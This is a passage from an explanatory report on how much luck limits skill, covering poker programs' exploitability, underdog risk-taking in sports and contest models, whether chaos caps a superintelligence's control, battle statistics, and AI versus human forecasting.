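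Without a machine to check, it would be a mistake to assume that the best humans play almost perfectly. In 2015, the best humans appeared to be the best no-limit players in the world, since they had just beaten the strongest program. Less than two years later, Libratus won 0.147 big blinds per hand against players of the same standard. That edge raises a player's chance of finishing ahead after 10,000 hands from 50% to 85%. Lambrecht's records of humans playing one another couldn't have revealed it, because nobody in them was that good. Libratus's win rate is also only a minimum for what perfect play could win against such players, since nobody knows how far Libratus is from perfect.

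### Unbeatable play and the most profitable play

An equilibrium strategy guarantees that you won't lose on average, but it doesn't win as much as possible. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if you choose at random among the three signs, nobody can beat you in the long run. But if your opponent always plays rock, you'll win only as often as you lose, while a player who noticed would choose paper and win every round.

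What the older limit poker programs lose to Cepheus can differ greatly from what they would lose to an opponent who knew their strategy and made the best reply. Bowling and colleagues measured both losses for each program.

| Program | Loss per hand to Cepheus (big blinds) | Loss per hand to the best reply | Cepheus ahead after 100 hands | Best reply ahead after 100 hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 0.027 | 0.298 | 52% | 72% |
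| Hyperborean 2009 | 0.019 | 0.441 | 52% | 81% |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 0.008 | 0.106 | 51% | 58% |

The last two columns assume that the standard deviation stays at 5 big blinds. Against Hyperborean 2009, an almost perfect player wins only slightly more than half of 100-hand matches, while an opponent who fully knew its habits would win four in five, with the same rules and the same luck of the cards. The 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than the 2007 one did, even though it was much more exploitable, so results against one strong opponent can hide a serious weakness.

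No-limit programs had even larger weaknesses. Moravčík and colleagues tested three leading ones from 2014 and 2016 with a method that searches for a good reply to a known strategy. All three lost more than 3 big blinds per hand, at least four times as much as a player who folds every hand. The method found no way to profit from DeepStack, but a more thorough search might.

A much more intelligent player might win far more from humans than Libratus did, if it could work out how they play. Nobody has measured how much more, because a human's strategy isn't written down. According to Brown and Sandholm, existing methods for learning an opponent's strategy need too many hands to match what humans can do, except in small games. Trying to exploit an opponent is also risky. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who switches to paper against someone who always plays rock will lose if that person starts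 playing scissors.

For this reason, Libratus mostly didn't try to exploit its opponents, but used their play to find gaps in its own. Each night it worked out equilibrium replies to some of the opening bet sizes the humans had used most, and added these to its strategy by the next morning. Pluribus never changed its strategy in response to its opponents.

With more than two players, even the guarantee against losing disappears, because players may choose strategies from different equilibria and the combination may not be an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which everyone picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but players who choose separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. There is no proof that Pluribus can't lose, so the evidence for its strength is its record against professionals.

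A program's advantage over the best humans can also be temporary. Programs for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2 beat top players, but humans learned to beat them after practicing more against them. Brown and Sandholm suggest this may be because the methods used to build those programs aren't guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

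## Allowing for players who choose their risks

So far this report has treated the standard deviation as a fixed property of each game, but players control part of it. The weaker side usually wants more luck and the stronger side wants less. In poker, for example, players decide how much to bet. An amateur who bets everything on most hands turns a long evening, in which the professional's small edges would add up, into a few large gambles. This improves the amateur's chances, but the professional still has an advantage because they can fold and wait for a strong hand.

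### What extra risk is worth

Suppose a basketball team expects to lose by 10 points, and the standard deviation of the final margin is also 10. To win, the team has to do more than one standard deviation better than expected, which happens 16% of the time. Now suppose it adopts a riskier style that lowers its expected margin by 2 points but doubles the standard deviation to 20. It now expects to lose by 12, but that is only 0.6 standard deviations, so it wins 27% of the time.

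The favourite wants less risk. If it can halve the standard deviation of the final margin to 5 points, its 10-point lead equals two standard deviations and its chance of winning rises from 84% to 98%.

The table gives the underdog's chance for different amounts of risk and different prices paid for it.

| Standard deviation of the margin | Risk costs nothing | Risk costs 2 points | Risk costs 10 points |
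|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 12% | 2% |
| 20 | 31% | 27% | 16% |
| 40 | 40% | 38% | 31% |
| 80 | 45% | 44% | 40% |

Doubling the standard deviation helps this team if it lowers the team's expected margin by less than 10 points, the size of its original expected deficit. At exactly 10 points, the team wins 16% of the time, as it did before. Further down the table, the chance of winning approaches 50% but never passes it, because a symmetric gamble can at best make the skill gap irrelevant.

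Taking more risk multiplies a heavy underdog's chance of winning by far more than a slight underdog's. If luck follows the bell curve, a side that expects to lose by 50 points with a standard deviation of 10 wins about once in 3.5 million contests. Doubling the standard deviation raises that to about once in 160. Most records of real games come from fairly even matches, in which neither side has much reason to gamble, so a standard deviation taken from those records probably understates the luck in a lopsided match.

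Adding luck is also easier than removing it. Suppose each team contributes half of the variance in the margin. If the favourite removes all the luck from its own play and the underdog changes nothing, the underdog's chance falls from 16% to 8%. But if the underdog has already raised its chance to 27% by playing more wildly, the same change by the favourite lowers it only to 26%. To lower it much further, the favourite would also have to reduce the luck in the underdog's play.

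### Underdogs in basketball and football

Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, works out when a team should start gambling. A play worth *v* points that succeeds with probability *p* adds *vp* to a team's expected score and *v*²*p*(1 − *p*) to its variance. Add these up over the plays that remain, do the same for the opponent, and calculate

Z = (μ − μₒ) / √(σ² + σₒ²)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the team's final score, and μₒ and σₒ² are the opponent's. The chance of winning is Φ(Z), so the best plan is the one with the highest Z.

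In one of Skinner's examples, a team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-pointers, against an opponent that makes 55% of its two-pointers. Shooting only threes lowers the team's average score by 10% and raises the variance by about 90%. Under the rule, the team should switch when its deficit exceeds about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or 8 points with 20 possessions left. A team 10 points behind at that stage would raise its chance of winning only from about 2.9% to 3.3%.

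Football offers bigger gambles. Skinner imagines a team with three plays: a 3-yard run that works 90% of the time, a 10-yard pass that works 25% of the time, and a 50-yard "Hail Mary" pass that works 2% of the time. The run gains the most yards on average. But a team that needs 40 yards in 10 plays can't get there by running, while short passes succeed 22% of the time and Hail Marys 18%. If it needs 50 yards, short passes succeed only 8% of the time and Hail Marys still succeed 18%. (The example ignores the rule that a team must gain 10 yards every four plays.)

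The underdog can also shorten the game, since the repetition formula implies that skill matters less over fewer trials. Suppose a team that makes 50% of its shots faces one that makes 55%, and possessions normally last 16 seconds. Over 48 minutes each team gets 90 possessions, and the underdog wins about 25% of the time. If the underdog uses the full 24 seconds allowed for each of its own possessions, each team gets 72, and the underdog's chance rises to about 27%, assuming it shoots as well when it stalls.

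Skinner recommends that the favourite use Hack-a-Shaq, a tactic in which a team deliberately fouls an opponent so that he takes free throws. Two free throws, worth one point each, have half the variance of a single two-point shot with the same success rate. A team with a comfortable lead late in the game can therefore gain from fouling even if this slightly raises the opponent's average score.

These results assume that plays are statistically independent, which Skinner considers close enough to the truth given the evidence on basketball shots. The simplest examples also assume that a play works equally well however often a team uses it. Defences adapt, so Skinner tries a version in which three-point accuracy falls as a team takes a larger share of threes. The best long-run mix is then about 21% threes, with a higher share for a team that is far behind and short of time. In a long enough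 game, variance stops mattering and the team should maximise its average score.

Real teams follow only half of this advice. Goldman and Rao's *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?* examines four years of play-by-play records from the NBA, the American professional basketball league. Trailing teams kept taking threes even as the success rate of threes fell relative to twos, as a team that wants more risk should. Leading teams should have become less cautious as their lead shrank, but they became more cautious. Trailing teams also shot better, which Goldman and Rao attribute to the motivating effect of being behind. A favourite that managed its risks properly would presumably suffer fewer upsets than the records suggest.

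Skinner notes that coaches might avoid good gambles because the strategy that gives an underdog its best chance also makes a humiliating defeat more likely, and such a defeat can get them fired. Weightlifters choose the weight for each attempt, and *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) finds that they attempt heavier weights, relative to their personal bests, under pressure from competitors ranked either above or below them.

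### Contests in which all the luck is chosen

A basketball team can choose only between shots worth two and three points, but some gambles are much more lopsided. Suppose an underdog needs 11 extra points and can take a bet that gains 11 points nine times in ten and loses 99 points otherwise. The bet is fair because its average gain is zero, and it wins the game 90% of the time. So the 50% ceiling no longer holds if the underdog can risk large enough losses, and any theory of chosen risk needs a limit on how much a player can lose.

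The General Lotto game has such a limit. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty*, give the standard result. Each side has a budget that it must keep to on average, and it may spend any random amount, though never less than zero. The side that spends more wins. If the weaker side has *A* and the stronger side *B*, the weaker side wins with probability

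*A* / (2*B*)

With budgets of 1 and 10, the weaker side wins 5% of the time, compared with 9% in the raffle. The stronger side does best by spending a random amount between 0 and 20, with all amounts equally likely. The weaker side spends nothing nine times in ten. The rest of the time, it copies the stronger side's strategy and wins half of those contests.

All the luck in this game comes from the players' own choices, and even the favourite randomises. If it always spent exactly 10, the underdog could spend slightly more than 10 about one time in ten and win nearly 10% of contests. Randomising halves the underdog's chance of winning. The favourite therefore prefers a steady performance only when the underdog can't tailor a gamble to beat a known performance.

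Extra randomness can also hurt the player who adds it. Suppose both sides have a budget of 1, so each wins half the time. If one side flips a coin to decide whether its budget will be 2 or nothing, its chance of winning falls to 37.5%, even though the opponent doesn't know how the coin landed. Paarporn and colleagues show that randomising a fixed budget in this way never helps. It can help when both sides pay for what they use. A commander who assigns troops to two fronts at random, so that the enemies can't tell how strong each front is, can do up to four times as well as with the best fixed assignment.

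Players may choose their effort as well as their risk. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2022) reports that the central finding of earlier work by Hvide (2002) was that such players take as much risk and make as little effort as possible. In the paper's own model, identical players choose an effort and then add any fair gamble to it, but their output can't fall below zero. With this "stop-loss", they do make an effort. When the prize is 1 and the cost is the square of effort, gambling lowers each player's effort from an average of 0.67 to 0.50 if there are two players, but raises it from 0.18 to 0.22 if there are ten. A stricter limit on losses raises effort further, up to the most that players would accept and still take part.

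Free choice among fair gambles is less artificial than it sounds. *Distributional Competition* (2026) notes that it is mathematically equivalent to each contestant running a continuous random process. A gambler who keeps making small fair bets, and decides in advance at what gain or loss to stop, can build almost any fair gamble.

In a race, players can change their risks as the gap between them changes. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) models two rivals whose choices affect how much the gap varies but not how it moves on average. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a condition specified in the paper, both take risks while the race is close, so one of them soon takes a clear lead.

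Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, lets the risky move change average progress as well as risk. Two rivals pay a running cost, and only the one in front can win, at a random moment. If both make steady progress, the gap never closes, so the follower takes the risky move however poor its average return is. The follower gives up once the gap is too large, and does so sooner when the gamble is worse. The leader ignores a gamble that is worse than steady progress. If the gamble is slightly better, the leader takes it when the follower is about to quit, because one more jump ahead may end the contest. The same reasoning applies when Liu extends the model to let the follower win from behind at a lower rate.

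### Pinball and the limits of prediction

In all these models, players can add or remove luck but cannot foresee it. People dispute what a very intelligent pinball player could do about luck that nobody can foresee.

AI Impacts bases its argument on a pinball game with three disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, set 5 centimetres apart. A ball slightly off its intended path hits a disk's curved edge at a slightly different angle. The bounce doubles the difference in angle, and by the next disk the error is at least five times as large. At that rate, an atom-sized error grows as large as the disks after 12 bounces. AI Impacts concludes that skill has a ceiling, because nobody can plan a consistently good strategy around events they can't predict.

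Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, extend the argument to other chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, do worse than historical averages after about ten days. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable too, which would make people harder to manipulate. They accept that machines still have plenty of room to outperform humans at many tasks, and that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't.

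Critics reply that good players don't need to predict those bounces. AI Impacts itself describes how professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so that it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made the same point about experts, and added that people cope with weather largely by preparing for whatever comes. Pinball professionals, like the favourite in a basketball game, choose the plays with the least variance.

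A player can also correct errors before they grow. *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control* (2014) gives the minimum information needed to do this in simple (linear) systems. If errors grow by a factor λ in each unit of time, a controller needs at least log₂ λ bits per unit of time, summed over every direction in which errors grow. By this measure, correcting errors that grow fivefold per bounce takes at least about 2.3 bits per bounce.

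A forecaster needs all of that information at the start. Twelve bounces take about 28 bits, enough to narrow a measurement from a couple of centimetres to the size of an atom, and 24 bounces would take 56 bits, far beyond any possible measurement. A controller needs only a few bits at a time. Someone who could measure the ball to within a millimetre after each bounce and nudge it back on course would be off by about 5 millimetres at the next disk, and could keep correcting it indefinitely. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (2020) proves a similar theorem for chaotic systems, giving the smallest average data rate that can keep such a system close to a chosen pattern of motion.

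Some unstable systems can be controlled without forecasting their motion. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, whose swings are chaotic. Rapid vibration can hold it upright.

Fast feedback also works against human opponents. The rock-paper-scissors robot described earlier wins by seeing its opponent's hand instead of guessing it. Sony's robot Ace does something similar in table tennis, a much richer game. According to Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players*, nine cameras track the ball's position, three more camera systems measure its spin, and the robot learned its control by trial and error without a pre-programmed model. Bloomberg Law's *Ping Pong Robot Uses Agentic AI to Beat Expert Human Players* (2026) reports that it beat some expert players. Ace shows the value of quick measurement,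 but a table tennis ball in flight isn't chaotic, so the robot's success doesn't settle what anyone could do with a chaotic system.

Control also has limits. When a pinball is away from the flippers, the player can change its path only by nudging the machine, and a tilt sensor limits how hard. Errors in the atmosphere grow in a vast number of directions, and a controller would need to measure and intervene in each. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader points out that a chaotic system stops following the plan once the controller loses contact with it, and that opponents may be correcting it too. A much less intelligent opponent can cancel a clever intervention by reacting faster, and one who makes decisions at random is hard to steer at all. Whether an AI could keep control over years, as long-horizon plans require, is a separate question.

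AI Impacts has proved that nobody can forecast a pinball for more than about 12 bounces after launching it if they can't touch it again. This doesn't give a maximum score for a player with flippers. Critics have shown that some unpredictable systems are controllable, so skill doesn't always require prediction, but they haven't shown that markets, armies or governments are controllable in the same way. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that humans have probably not found all the regularities in the world, since the same reasoning about chaos would wrongly imply that humans can't plan either. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us how much regularity remains. The limit for an active player is an empirical question that depends on how fast errors grow, how often the player can measure and intervene, and what the opponents do meanwhile.

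### Checking who controls the luck

Before putting a standard deviation into any formula, it is worth asking who can change it.

- **Who picks the time?** If an underdog's chance is 10% on most days and 40% on a few, and it can recognise a good day and wait for one, the right estimate is 40%. Deciding when the contest ends matters too, since a shorter one usually favours the weaker side. (Surprise and timing in war come next.)
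- **Who picks the place?** The stronger side wants ground where its actions have predictable effects, like the ramps on a pinball table, and the weaker side usually wants the opposite. But complicated ground isn't automatically lucky. A difficult chess position gives the better player more chances to outplay the weaker one.
- **Who sets the rules?** Check whether losers can risk more than they have, whether they can quit or try again, and what moves are legal. The 12-bounce limit assumes that nobody holds a magnet over the table.
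- **Who gathers information first?** In the Lotto game with budgets of 1 and 10, the weaker side wins 5% of the time when neither sees the other's choice. If the favourite has to commit first and the underdog can see its choice, this rises to 10%. If the underdog has to commit first, the favourite can spend slightly more every time, well within its budget, and the underdog never wins.

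## Estimating chance in battles and wars

In *On War*, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called war "of all branches of human activity the most like a gambling game". A commander knows his own position but has to judge the enemy's from unreliable reports, so he plans by probabilities, and accidents then upset his plans. The danger of war also demands courage, which often takes the form of trusting to luck. Better scouting could reduce the uncertainty, but Clausewitz thought a margin for accident would remain in both small and large matters.

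Another translation has "a game of cards", and many readers have thought the game was something like poker. Murray (2023), in *Geniuses Dare to Ride Their Luck*, objects that poker, bridge and blackjack reached Germany only after Clausewitz's death. He proposes faro, skat and ombre instead. Rocky Mountain Navy's blog post *Wargame SITREP 231009 N5 Plans* (2023) quotes his description of faro as almost pure chance with a lot of cheating. Murray concludes that Clausewitz thought war much less predictable than modern readers assume.

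The choice of game matters much less if Clausewitz meant skat than if he meant faro, since skat and poker have about the same level of luck in the Heidelberg ratings. Whichever game he meant, the analogy also fails in one respect, because card players get their hands at random while states raise, train and equip their armies. Some of what would be luck at cards is therefore an advantage in resources in war.

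### Decisiveness

The ratio form can replace the analogy with a number, the exponent *r*, which sets how much strength counts. Hirshleifer called it the "mass effect parameter" in 1989. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, quotes a later paper where Hirshleifer says it scales "the decisiveness of fighting effort disparities", and "decisiveness" is the clearer name.

In the best-known theory of combat, the larger of two equally good armies always wins. In 1916 Frederick Lanchester assumed that every soldier can fire at any enemy, so an army loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. An army's fighting strength is then proportional to the square of its size. If 2,000 soldiers meet 1,000 of equal quality, they destroy the smaller force and have about 1,730 left. If the soldiers can't concentrate their fire, as in guerrilla fighting, the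 larger side has 1,000 left.

Real casualties fall partly at random, and Hwang suggests deriving a contest formula from that randomness, but a rough calculation shows that it would add little luck in large battles. Suppose each side's chance of taking the next casualty is proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. When 102 soldiers fight 100, the larger force wins about 60% of the time. When 10,200 fight 10,000, it wins about 99% of the time, because the luck of thousands of separate shots averages out. If much larger armies often lose, the cause must be something that affects a whole army at once, such as a panic, an ambush or a bad order. Such luck affects many shots together, so it doesn't average out.

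### Fitting the formulas to battles

Hirshleifer relied on plausibility alone to judge which wars suit the ratio form and which suit the difference form. Hwang tested both forms on records of real fighting.

The larger of Hwang's two sets of records comes from Gaston Bodart's 1908 catalogue. The set covers 315 European battles and gives the winner, the loser and the number of men on each side. Of these battles, 108 belong to the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701, though Hwang calls the set seventeenth-century. The median army had 15,000 men. Since every entry has a winner, Hwang tossed a coin for each battle to decide whether to enter it from the winner's side or the loser's. He then estimated the parameters that made the recorded results most likely, adjusting for particular armies and wars.

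The fitted decisiveness was 0.70. With the other adjustments at zero, an army twice as large as its opponent wins 62% of the time, and the statistical margin of error runs from about 58% to 66%. Entering every battle from both sides raises the decisiveness to 0.80 and the win probability to 64%.

The second set has 188 entries from the Second World War, which Hwang took from the work of Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel. Dupuy's ratios compare "combat power", which includes more than the number of soldiers. The fitted decisiveness was 3.42, so a side with twice its opponent's combat power wins 91% of the time.

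| Advantage of the stronger side | Early modern battles, ratio form | Early modern battles, difference form (smaller army has 15,000 men) | Second World War, ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | 57% | 54% | 80% |
| 2 to 1 | 62% | 57% | 91% |
| 3 to 1 | 68% | 64% | 98% |
| 5 to 1 | 76% | 77% | 99.6% |
| 10 to 1 | 83% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The ratio form fits the early modern battles much better. Both forms have the same number of parameters, but the recorded results are about 300,000 times as likely under the ratio form. Hwang also fitted a combined formula with a parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The best-fitting value was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. Hwang later used the combined formula in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (2012) to study how states divide their resources between weapons and productive investment.

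The difference form also gives absurd results for small armies. With Hwang's fitted value, 20,000 men would have only a 60% chance of beating an army with no men. Hirshleifer argues that even an unopposed conqueror can't carry off everything. That may be true of the spoils of a war, but it doesn't apply to who wins a battle.

Hirshleifer's claim that reinforcements matter most between nearly equal armies is wrong at a decisiveness of 0.70, where each extra soldier raises the chance of winning by less than the one before. The claim is nearly right at 3.42, where an extra soldier helps most when an army has 84% of the enemy's strength.

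The two estimates don't show that luck had largely disappeared from battle by 1944. A headcount leaves out training, weapons and ground, which makes numbers look less decisive. If half the variation in the recorded ratios were error, the fitted decisiveness would be about half the real one. Dupuy's ratios cover more of what makes an army strong, but he already knew the results of the battles when he worked them out, which could bias the estimate upwards.

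The Second World War estimate also appears less precise than reported, because its 188 entries seem to be 94 engagements, each entered once from each side. The largest ratio in the data, 7.54, is the reciprocal of the smallest, 0.1326, and the median is exactly 1. If each engagement was entered twice, the margin of error is about 40% wider than the standard error implies, and the win probability at two to one could range from about 74% to 98%.

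Neither formula has a hard cap, so neither estimate can reveal one.

### From battles to wars

A war usually contains many battles, which should help the stronger side. If that side has a 62% chance of winning each battle, independent of the others, it has a 77% chance of winning more than half of nine battles and about an 89% chance of winning more than half of 25.

Superior strength appears to help much less in whole wars than in single battles. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), studied wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other in armed forces and population. The stronger side won about 70% of them, which in the ratio form implies a decisiveness of at most about 0.5, lower than Hwang's figure for single battles. The weaker side won about one in eight of these wars in the early nineteenth century and more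 than half after 1950.

Arreguín-Toft explains much of this by strategy. When the weaker side fought differently from the stronger one, for example by meeting a conventional invasion with guerrilla warfare, it won more than 60% of the time. When both sides fought conventionally, it usually lost. The weaker side in these wars often did what an underdog should do and refused the kind of contest in which the favourite's advantage counts most.

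Motivation also matters. Clausewitz treated a side's power as the product of its means and its will. A great power with ten times the means but a fifth of its opponent's determination would be only twice as strong, and at a decisiveness of 0.70 it would win 62% of the time. Because nobody has a good unit for determination, analysts can use a calculation like this to explain almost any result after the fact but can predict few results with it.

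Researchers disagree about how much material strength matters even in conventional battles. Hwang summarises Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) as arguing that an army's doctrine and tactics largely determine results in modern war, and that superior numbers can sometimes be almost irrelevant. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes a study by Rotte and Schmidt (2002), which found that numerical superiority had stayed important throughout the past four centuries, while a technological advantage had no clear effect. Both can be right, because superior numbers can help on average and still count for little against an army that knows how to avoid being hit.

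The battles of a war aren't independent. An army that loses the first battle by bad luck enters the second one smaller, so early luck can affect later results. Clausewitz describes factors that counter this effect. A country can't use all of its fortresses, territory and people at once, and allies often join late to restore the balance. The defeated side may also treat its defeat as temporary and try again.

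### Measuring the skill of commanders

A popular story suggests that great generals are merely lucky. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Enrico Fermi supposedly asked General Leslie Groves what makes a general great. Groves answered that a great general has won five battles in a row, and that about three generals in a hundred have done so. Fermi replied that if the sides are usually evenly matched, the chance of winning five in a row is (1/2)⁵, or about three in a hundred.

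The story may not be true. *"Great generals" and mathematics*, a discussion on the Straight Dope message board, traces the published versions to W. Edwards Deming's 1980s book *Out of the Crisis* and to Carl Sagan. Sagan said he heard it at Chicago, where he was a student in the 1950s and where many veterans of the Manhattan Project worked. He never met Fermi, and his version doesn't mention Groves. One contributor reports that neither the memoir by Fermi's wife nor a biography of Groves includes the story. It is therefore part of physicists' oral tradition, perhaps based on a real conversation.

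The arithmetic is right for a general who fights exactly five even battles, but a general who fights ten has an 11% chance of winning five in a row at some point.

Luck alone can predict about the right number of great generals even when the great ones really are better. If every battle were a coin flip, 3.1% of generals would win their first five. Suppose instead that half of all generals win 60% of their battles and the other half win 40%. Then 4.4% would win their first five, and 88% of those would belong to the better half. It would take the records of several hundred generals to distinguish 4.4% reliably from 3.1%, so an offhand estimate of "three in a hundred" can't show whether skill mattered.

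A more direct method is to ask historians who commanded well. Dupuy's organisation compiled the HERO data set, which covers major battles from 1600 onwards and includes experts' ratings of leadership, morale, intelligence and other qualities. Rotte and Schmidt used it to estimate how much each factor changes the attacker's chance of winning.

| Factor | Change in the attacker's chance of winning |
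|---|---|
| Better leadership | +45 points |
| Better morale | +27 points |
| Better intelligence | +26 points |
| Better logistics | +20 points |
| Surprise | +14 points |
| Raising the force ratio by one, for example from 2.2 to 3.2 | +5 points |

On these figures, good leadership is worth far more than an additional army as large as the enemy's. Surprise also gives the attacker a substantial advantage, which is part of why it helps to choose when to fight. Clausewitz points out that if one side would gain from waiting four weeks, the other should prefer to fight now. But the other side may still not attack, he adds, because defence is the stronger form of war and attacking would mean giving up that advantage.

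The leadership figure is probably too high. The historians knew who had won when they rated the commanders, and it is easy to see good leadership in a victory. Suppose leadership made no difference, but historians rated the winner as the better led 73% of the time. The side with the better rating would then win 73% of battles and the other side 27%, a gap about as large as the one Rotte and Schmidt found.

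Jia and Skaperdas think the bias is limited. They cite Reiter and Stam (1998), who argue that hindsight would have made nearly every rated quality correlate strongly with victory, but only a few do. This is some reassurance about the ratings as a whole, but less about leadership, which has the strongest link with victory in Rotte and Schmidt's results.

Ethan Arsht tried to avoid historians' ratings in *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it* (2017). He borrowed the baseball statistic "wins above replacement", which compares a player's contribution with that of an ordinary substitute. He collected data on about 3,600 battles and 6,600 generals from Wikipedia. A model estimated how likely an ordinary general would have been to win each battle with the same numbers of troops, and each general gained or lost credit according to the actual result. A general's final score is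 the sum of these credits over all their battles.

Napoleon won 38 of the 43 battles in the data, while the model's estimate for an ordinary general in his place is about 21. That gives him more than 16 wins above replacement, the highest total by a wide margin. Julius Caesar came second with about 7. Luck can't plausibly explain Napoleon's record, because a general with an even chance in every battle would win at least 38 of 43 only about once in 8 million careers.

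The record still doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to Napoleon himself. The model accounts for the size of his army but not its training, organisation or officers, so the general gets the credit for all of them. The score adds up over battles, so it favours generals who fought often over equally good ones who fought rarely. Wikipedia also covers some wars, and some countries' victories, much more thoroughly than others.

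Most generals fight too few battles to show how much of their success is skill and how much is luck. By the repetition formula, a general with a 60% chance of winning each battle must fight 65 to have a 95% chance of a winning record. In a list of thousands of generals, those near the top will on average be both better and luckier than the rest, so their scores overstate their skill.

### Why the record is biased

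The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that states usually take the advantages they can see into account when they bargain. If both sides know who would win, the weaker one can make concessions to avoid a war, so some of the most predictable wars never happen. The wars that do happen tend to start over things the two sides can't see or disagree about, which researchers can't measure either.

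Battle records can understate the advantage of numbers if weaker armies give in without fighting. Suppose one army is always twice as large as the other. In half the cases, the smaller army has a hidden strength, such as good fortifications, that makes the contest even. In the other half, it has none and would lose 90% of the time. If every pair fought, the larger army would win 70% of the battles, which corresponds to a decisiveness of 1.2. But if the smaller armies without a hidden strength give in, only the even contests appear in the record. The larger army wins half of these, so a researcher would conclude that numbers don't matter.

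Selection therefore tends to make war look more dependent on luck than it would if strong states attacked whoever they liked. Selection also affects battles, because a commander who sees he is badly outmatched will often retreat.

Mistakes about who won have a similar effect. If a catalogue names the wrong winner in one battle out of ten, even an invincible army will appear to lose 10% of the time. The records would show a 90% cap on win rates, like the 83% cap in Rando-chess, although no such cap exists in the fighting. Both sides often claim victory, so catalogues that record every battle as a win or a loss will contain such errors. An army can also win a battle but suffer losses that make it lose the war, so the estimate depends on what the researcher counts as a victory.

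Skill and resources are hard to separate because each affects the other. A ruler may give the best general the best troops, which makes him look more skilful than he is, or send him to the most difficult front, which makes him look less skilful. If commanders send extra men where they expect to struggle, large armies will fight the harder battles, and numbers will look less decisive than they are.

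Jia and Skaperdas add that the fighting changes the size of the forces. A side that is clearly winning may hold back its reserves, which makes numbers look less important than they are. A side that is clearly losing may stop sending men, which makes numbers look more important, because its defeat then appears to come from its small size. They expect the problem to be worse in small engagements than in large battles, and they advise researchers to leave out cases where the result may have affected the size of the forces. They also recommend looking for something that affected an army's size but had no other connection with the result.

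Pooling battles from different centuries is also a problem because weapons and tactics change. Rotte and Schmidt divide the time since 1600 into seven periods of military technology. This avoids averaging musket battles with tank battles, but it leaves fewer battles in each period, so each estimate has a wider margin of error.

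## Testing the limit in forecasting contests

Nobody can refight a war to see how often each side would win, but many people can forecast the same war, and a few months later their forecasts can be compared with what happened. Forecasting contests are therefore testing whether human experts are already near the limit that chance sets. This requires a challenger that keeps improving, and AI systems now fill that role. In about a year, they have gone from far behind the best human forecasters to roughly level with them.

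### A prediction that humans are near the limit

In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They made the prediction in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, as part of a wider argument that AI is a normal technology. They argue that chess programs easily beat people because chess rewards fast calculation, which few real tasks require. In many other areas, including forecasting and persuasion, they expect a high "irreducible error", an error nobody can avoid because the events are partly random, and they think people are already close to it.

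The humans in this prediction are strong competitors because they are trained, preferably work in teams, and have simple automated tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't clear how much to allow for small, well-known human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens 70% of the time.) They also don't define "meaningfully", so it is unclear whether a narrow win by an AI that never got tired of reading would count against their prediction.

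Persuasion is harder to test than forecasting. In one set of experiments, researchers asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, or had the AI try to persuade them to give up a £20 bonus to charity. Believing a claim requires no sacrifice, and many people give to charity anyway. An experiment in which an AI persuaded people to seriously harm themselves would be unethical, so most of the useful evidence comes from forecasting.

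In the past, people have underestimated how well anyone can forecast. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting political and economic predictions from experts, and reported in a 2005 book that they were barely better than chimps throwing darts. Tetlock then found a small group of people, whom he called superforecasters, who were good at it, although a reader of the earlier result could reasonably have concluded that politics was almost all luck. Similarly, the best human no-limit poker players of 2015 looked like the best possible until Libratus beat players of that standard.

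### How a forecast earns its score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the score will average

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the error the forecaster adds. When the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, while one who says 50% or 90% has an average of 0.25.

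Researchers can't separate the two terms, because they see only the total and nobody knows *p*. An average of 0.25 could come from perfect forecasts of coin flips or from poor forecasts of events with a 70% chance. The first term also depends on what information a forecaster can get. Suppose events that look 70% likely come in two equally common kinds, one with a 90% chance and one with a 50% chance. A forecaster whose source distinguishes the two kinds can average 0.17, below the supposed minimum of 0.21. A camera used to predict a coin toss lowers the first term in the same way.

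A forecasting score means little on its own. As Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), a forecaster who is right every time about whether the sun will rise has shown no skill. We can only compare forecasters on the same questions and include some groups whose ability we roughly know, such as the general public or CIA analysts.

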